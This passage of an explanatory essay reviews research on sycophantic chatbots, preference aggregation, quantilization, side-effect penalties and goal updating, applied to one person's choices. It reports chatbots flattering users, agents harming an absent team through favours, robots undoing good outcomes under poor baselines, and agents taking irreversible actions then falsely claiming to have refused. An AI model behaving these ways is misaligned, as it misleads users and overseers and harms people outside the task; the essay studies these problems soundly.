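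Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often chatbots do this. Across 11 models, most of them now well behind the best available, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots took the writer's side 51% of the time.

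The researchers then ran three experiments comparing a chatbot reply that endorsed the person's behaviour with one that criticised it. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which others had judged them wrong. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
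| Imagined quarrel, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair meant being ready to apologise, improve the situation or change one's behaviour. The 10% drop in the live chat was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had read endorsements apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

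People still liked the flattery. In the live chat and the experiment on warmth, people who were flattered trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. If a company trained its chatbot on such reactions, the chatbot would flatter people more.

These results compare approval with disapproval. In the live chat, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (the instructions are in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). There was no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic. The real quarrels were also chosen to be ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to stand firm, and pushing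 those people to apologise would not have served them better.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This fits the suspicion that disapproval produced part of the effect in the quarrel experiments, though the two teams measured different things.

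Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers think comparing the two made ordinary company less satisfying. Their statistical analysis supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

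Many other outcomes didn't change. The flattered participants spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt no less understood by them. They were no less intellectually humble, and their emotional wellbeing was about the same.

In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. None of them had used it for three weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have chosen differently after learning how it might affect their enjoyment of their friends. Some might accept a loss of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale in order to feel understood.

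Average effects on wellbeing are small, including the effects of leaving social media. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using it didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier. If feeds and chatbots routinely ruined the other things people cared about, we would expect larger differences. The effects may be small partly because a feed or chatbot controls only what appears on a screen, and the user still makes other decisions, such as whom to have dinner with.

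A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this and found no larger effects among participants who had weaker social ties or trusted AI advice more to begin with, but a study of this size would probably miss rare cases of serious harm. A measure of general wellbeing can also miss damage to particular preferences. The woman's mood could be the same after three weeks whether or not she had made up with her sister.

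## Ways to act on one preference with less damage to the others

The woman still has a report to finish, and her wish to write without the urge to stop may be worth acting on. She can protect her other preferences by learning more about what she wants before she starts, searching less hard for the best plan, counting side effects against a plan, or changing her goal as she goes. Researchers developed most of these methods for AI systems that act on people's behalf, but a person can use versions of them.

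### Asking about more scenarios

She learns little from imagining one Tuesday, so she could imagine many other evenings and combine her answers. Armstrong has tried to turn this into a procedure an AI system could carry out for someone. The procedure weights the person's partial preferences by how strongly they hold each one, extends them to situations nobody asked about, and then combines them into a single ranking. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the others. Because a question can create a new preference, Armstrong keeps the questions short and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations.

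Combining the answers is harder than it looks. His post *Toy model piece #5* begins with his earlier method, which gives the preferred option in each comparison half a point, takes half a point from the other, and adds up the results. This example uses evenings in place of his letters. Suppose the woman gives five equally strong answers. She prefers writing in a café with a friend to dinner with friends, and prefers either of these to writing alone. She also prefers dinner to reading random articles and to scrolling through a feed.

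| Evening | Adding the points | Armstrong's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Café with a friend | 1 | 0.67 |
| Dinner with friends | 1 | 0 |
| Writing alone | −1 | −0.67 |
| Reading articles | −0.5 | −1 |
| Scrolling | −0.5 | −1 |

The old method ranks the café and dinner equally, although she said directly that she prefers the café. Dinner ties only because she compared it with more bad evenings. If she added that she prefers dinner to a trip to the dentist, dinner would rank first. Asking her to compare the café with reading articles might not help either, because she might just combine answers she had already given.

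The repair treats each answer as a claim about how far apart two evenings should be, so a preference with a weight of 1 means they should be 1 apart. It then chooses the numbers that minimise the sum of the squared errors in these distances. If dinner is at 0, the café at *a* and writing alone at −*c*, that sum is (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a* − *c*)², which is smallest when *a* and *c* are both 2/3. The café now scores higher than dinner, however many bad evenings she compares dinner with.

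But the table also shows a weakness. She never compared writing alone with scrolling, so their order comes from the arithmetic rather than from her, and the old method ranks scrolling higher while the repair ranks writing higher. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of options, the procedure gives both groups the same average value. When a reader asked why, Armstrong replied that we have no information to tell the groups apart. This is a reasonable default, but it would give a group of dreadful evenings the same average value as a group of splendid ones until someone asked her to compare them.

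A related problem is how much weight to give a preference that covers many situations. Armstrong averages the errors within each preference, so a preference doesn't gain influence by covering more comparisons. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, study the same problem for groups of people who each rank only some pairs of options. They prove that any rule satisfying a restricted form of majority rule must give everyone the same weight, however many pairs they rank.

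Adding up preferences also lets a large gain in one thing make up for losing another. For preferences about the kind of person someone wants to be, Armstrong therefore suggests something close to taking the lowest score instead of the total. The woman's hours total 12 whether she divides them as (4, 4, 4) or (10, 1, 1), but the lowest figure is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If being a good friend is part of who she is, the lowest figure may be a better guide than the total.

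Armstrong argued that the full procedure would avoid most disasters because it includes the preferences those disasters would violate. For example, human contact is sometimes painful, but few people would want a machine to spare them the pain by isolating them completely. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could extend preferences as the procedure requires. He values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this, though he assigned the problem to an earlier stage, where the procedure determines what a person's concepts refer to.

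Wei Dai also worried that many people have terrible preferences about their own preferences, which the procedure would build into the result. Armstrong said he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. Some people want to settle their values by doing philosophy, so a procedure faithful to them would have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong expected it to produce an adequate result instead, which such a person might accept but find partly arbitrary.

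Another reader pointed out that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the answer against. If so, the woman has no true ranking she could use to check whether she combined her answers correctly. She can still notice that a result would leave her without friends and ask more questions before acting on it.

### Searching less hard

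Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The woman might decide that 4 hours of writing a week is enough. A reader of the LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* describes how such a threshold might help schools. If teachers' pay rises with every point their students score, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If a bonus depends only on reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can earn it without teaching to the test, although bad teachers may still do so.

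However, a threshold doesn't specify which acceptable option to take. The ten-hour week also meets the 4-hour minimum for writing. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise method called quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do weighted by how likely they are to do them. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

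Suppose that over 100 ordinary weeks the woman would divide her time as follows.

| Weeks | Writing, rest, friends | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.91 |
| 25 | 3, 5, 4 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 6, 3, 3 | 3.99 |

With *q* at 0.1, she picks at random from the ten weeks with the most writing, which are the five with 6 hours and five of those with 4. She then writes for 5 hours on average instead of 2.65, and her average value rises from 3.99 to 4.07. A full search for the highest score would give her a value of 2.30.

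The method limits the harm from anything the score leaves out. Let p(a) be the probability that she ordinarily picks option *a*, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never below zero. Her ordinary expected cost is then

C = Σ p(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer discards every option outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. It therefore picks any option with a probability of at most p(a)/*q*. Its expected cost is at most

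Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = C/q.

With *q* at 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times the ordinary level, and with *q* at 0.01, at most a hundred times. It reaches that limit when all the harmful options are among the top scorers. For example, suppose 100 equally likely weeks have an average hidden harm of 1, and the single highest-scoring week accounts for the entire 100. Someone who always picks that week causes a harm of 100, while a quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 causes 10 on average.

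An alternative to quantilizing is to subtract points for unusual options and then take the one with the best total. *When to use quantilization* points out that this still tends to settle on one fixed action, which may do huge hidden harm. Taylor proved that quantilizing gets the highest score possible without choosing any option more than 1/*q* times as often as usual.

But the guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary options are. Suppose they include stimulants bought online, and one ordinary week in 1,000 ends in a disaster. If the disasters come from the strongest stimulants, which also keep her writing longest, the quantilizer with *q* at 0.1 can raise the weekly risk to 1 in 100. Over a year of independent weekly choices, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 5% to 41%. The guarantee still holds, but a tenfold increase in a small chance of disaster is too much. Taylor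 showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

The bound can also allow someone to lose an unmentioned benefit completely. Suppose the woman ordinarily misses lunch with her sister one week in ten, and each missed lunch counts as a harm. A bound of ten times the ordinary harm allows her to miss lunch every week. *When to use quantilization* finds that if the unmentioned effects can be good or bad without limit, only copying ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee.

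The choice of *q* depends on how the score goes wrong. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes the ordinary distribution as the region where the score is reliable. A larger *q* keeps a person closer to that region but includes more mediocre options. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results suggesting that harder optimisation stays useful when extreme values of the real goal are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become relatively more common, harder optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a crude goal can lead to better results than acting without one if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The woman can't easily estimate how common extreme errors are, but she can be more careful with drugs than with desks, because a new desk is unlikely to do her lasting harm.

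### Counting side effects against a plan

Another approach is to search as hard as before but subtract points for changing things the goal doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent at each step

reward − β × d,

where *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much this matters. Relative reachability measures *d* as the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world, compared with the baseline.

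In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room quickly and a vase is in its way. Suppose the robot can stand in 5 places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 10 states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 10, because it could break the vase later. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the 5 states in which the vase is broken, so *d* is 5/10, or 0.5. If it goes around the vase instead, it can still reach all 10.

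Suppose a robot earns 1 point for a direct route that breaks a vase and 0.9 for a slightly slower detour that doesn't. The penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5 multiplied by a weight, β. With β at 1, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. With β at 0.1, the direct route is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the robot breaks the vase. A suitable β still lets a robot make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

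Krakovna and colleagues also test a simpler penalty based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline. It fails because it is the same whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. The relative reachability penalty increases with the number of vases broken. When there are two vases, it is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of other goals, and measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. Suppose the woman is considering a new job with long hours. She estimates how well she could achieve four other goals, on a scale from 0 to 10. Keeping up friendships falls from 8 to 5, staying healthy falls from 7 to 6, changing careers stays at 6, and learning the guitar rises from 5 to 7 because she could afford lessons. The method counts gains as well as losses, so the average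 change is (3 + 1 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1.5. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says that counting both helps to avoid giving an agent reasons to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

The other goals don't have to be the ones people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals led agents to behave cautiously while still doing their tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who can't list everything they value. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) proves that, under standard assumptions, the penalty settles to a stable value as the agent learns. But the agents acted in small simulated grids, which contain far fewer ways to cause harm than a person's life does.

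If the baseline for measuring damage is the world as it was at the start, an agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. A woman using this baseline would count a friend's move abroad for a better job as damage, and might try to stop it.

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted creates a different problem. A robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The robot then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help. Similarly, if the woman earned a promotion by finishing the report, she would have a reason to turn the promotion down.

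The third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to undo a good result later, but the comparison has to include delayed effects, such as a vase breaking only after it has travelled along the belt. In the researchers' experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided all these problems with this baseline. The researchers don't claim to have found every way such a penalty can go wrong.

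A baseline also doesn't define a good outcome, since a miserable woman who changed nothing would incur no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure an agent's impact, not how well the agent has done.

For a person, the main weakness of these penalties is that they protect options whether or not anyone uses them. When the woman writes for ten hours one week, she can still see her friends the next, so she has lost almost no options. She could repeat this every week and incur a serious penalty only when her friends stopped inviting her. The method suits debts, operations and resignations better than gradual neglect.

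Penalties can make AI agents less harmful, but can also make them less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps. It also reduced how often agents granted favours, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applied to a harm the researchers had already identified, so the result doesn't show that a general penalty would reduce harms nobody had thought of. Automatic feedback about errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

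Choosing β remains difficult, because a small penalty allows harm and a large one prevents useful action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* presents a method that adjusts its equivalent of β while the agent works, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The method could suit repeated tasks where someone can recognise a bad result, but it is less helpful to a person deciding once whether to have a brain implant.

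### Changing the goal along the way

The theorems showing that a crude goal eventually does harm assume that nobody changes the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a human who can give the robot a new goal, or switch it off, at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a great deal of something the goal leaves out, for a tiny gain in its score, before the human could react. The safest choice would then be to switch it off at once.

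They therefore assume that the robot reduces an attribute the goal leaves out only to gain more of one it includes, and that it puts everything it frees up to that use. The human then chooses a goal containing the attributes where a little more of the scarce resource would currently do the most good. Close to the starting point, any increase in that goal is an improvement overall. She has to choose a new goal before the robot moves too far from that point, so the robot mustn't change the world too quickly compared with how often she checks.

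Writing is the right goal for the woman at first. If she reviews it after each extra hour, she stops at 4 hours a week. If she waits until she has added 4 hours, she overshoots to 6 and has to go back. If she waits until she has added 8, she reaches the ten-hour week before her first review.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the best result by combining regular updates with a ban on side effects. At each stage, the human names the attribute where more of the resource would do the most good and the one where it would do the least. The robot trades these two against each other according to the human's own values and leaves everything else unchanged. Here is how this could go for the woman, whose rest and friendship start out tied.

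| What she adjusts | Writing, rest, friends | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting week | 2, 5, 5 | 3.91 |
| Writing and rest | 3.5, 3.5, 5 | 4.11 |
| Writing and friends | 4.25, 3.5, 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Writing and rest | 3.875, 3.875, 4.25 | 4.16 |

The weeks approach her best one, (4, 4, 4), without her ever having to rank all her possible weeks. She only has to compare two things while the rest stay the same, which makes the "other things equal" in an ordinary preference literally true. This is hard in practice, because a person can keep an attribute the same only if they know it exists and can protect it.

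### Small trials, and who judges them

A person's closest equivalent is a small, reversible trial followed by a check on other parts of life. Before changing anything, the woman writes down how much she sleeps, what she spends, how often she sees her friends and how much she enjoys seeing them. She tries one change for two weeks, such as leaving her phone in the kitchen. She then compares those weeks with the period before, asks her sister whether she has noticed anything, and goes back to her old routine unless she decides to continue. The trial lets her see some of the effects that she could only imagine in an ecology check.

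The check has to come before any step she can't take back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports cases in which AI agents took irreversible actions and only afterwards claimed to have refused. A person can make a similar mistake by resigning from a job and only then asking whether she wants to leave.

Short trials also miss slow effects. If patients taking dopamine agonists developed impulse control disorders at a steady rate over the five years of the French study, a two-week trial would reveal the problem in only about 1 in 180 of them. A longer trial would reveal more cases but allow more damage, and although stopping the drug may end a gambling compulsion, the patient would still owe any debts.

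The method fails more seriously if the change alters the judgement a person uses to check the results. Suppose the woman tries the imagined drug that makes her care ten times as much about writing as about rest or friends. She adds an hour of writing at a time and carefully asks whether her life is better. She would once have stopped at (4, 4, 4), but an extra hour of writing there is now worth ten times as much to her as an hour of rest or friendship. She continues until she reaches (10, 1, 1), where an extra hour would be worth the same to her in all three.

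Each time she checked, she decided to continue. That was right by her new ranking, although her old ranking put that week near the bottom. More frequent checks wouldn't have helped, because she would have used the altered preferences every time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires the human's values to stay the same, and they stress that the robot mustn't hinder the human's ability to change its goal. A drug that makes her unwilling to stop taking it can break both conditions.

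She can partly protect herself by deciding beforehand what would make her stop, and by giving someone she trusts the authority to end the trial. Such an arrangement can be hard to keep, as it was for the patient who begged her family to limit her use of a brain stimulator and soon demanded it back. The woman could also wait until the drug has worn off before judging the trial, which works if her old preferences return. But her old preferences can be mistaken too. Someone afraid of company might decide beforehand to stop a treatment if it makes them go out more, and then give up a change they would have come to value for good reasons.
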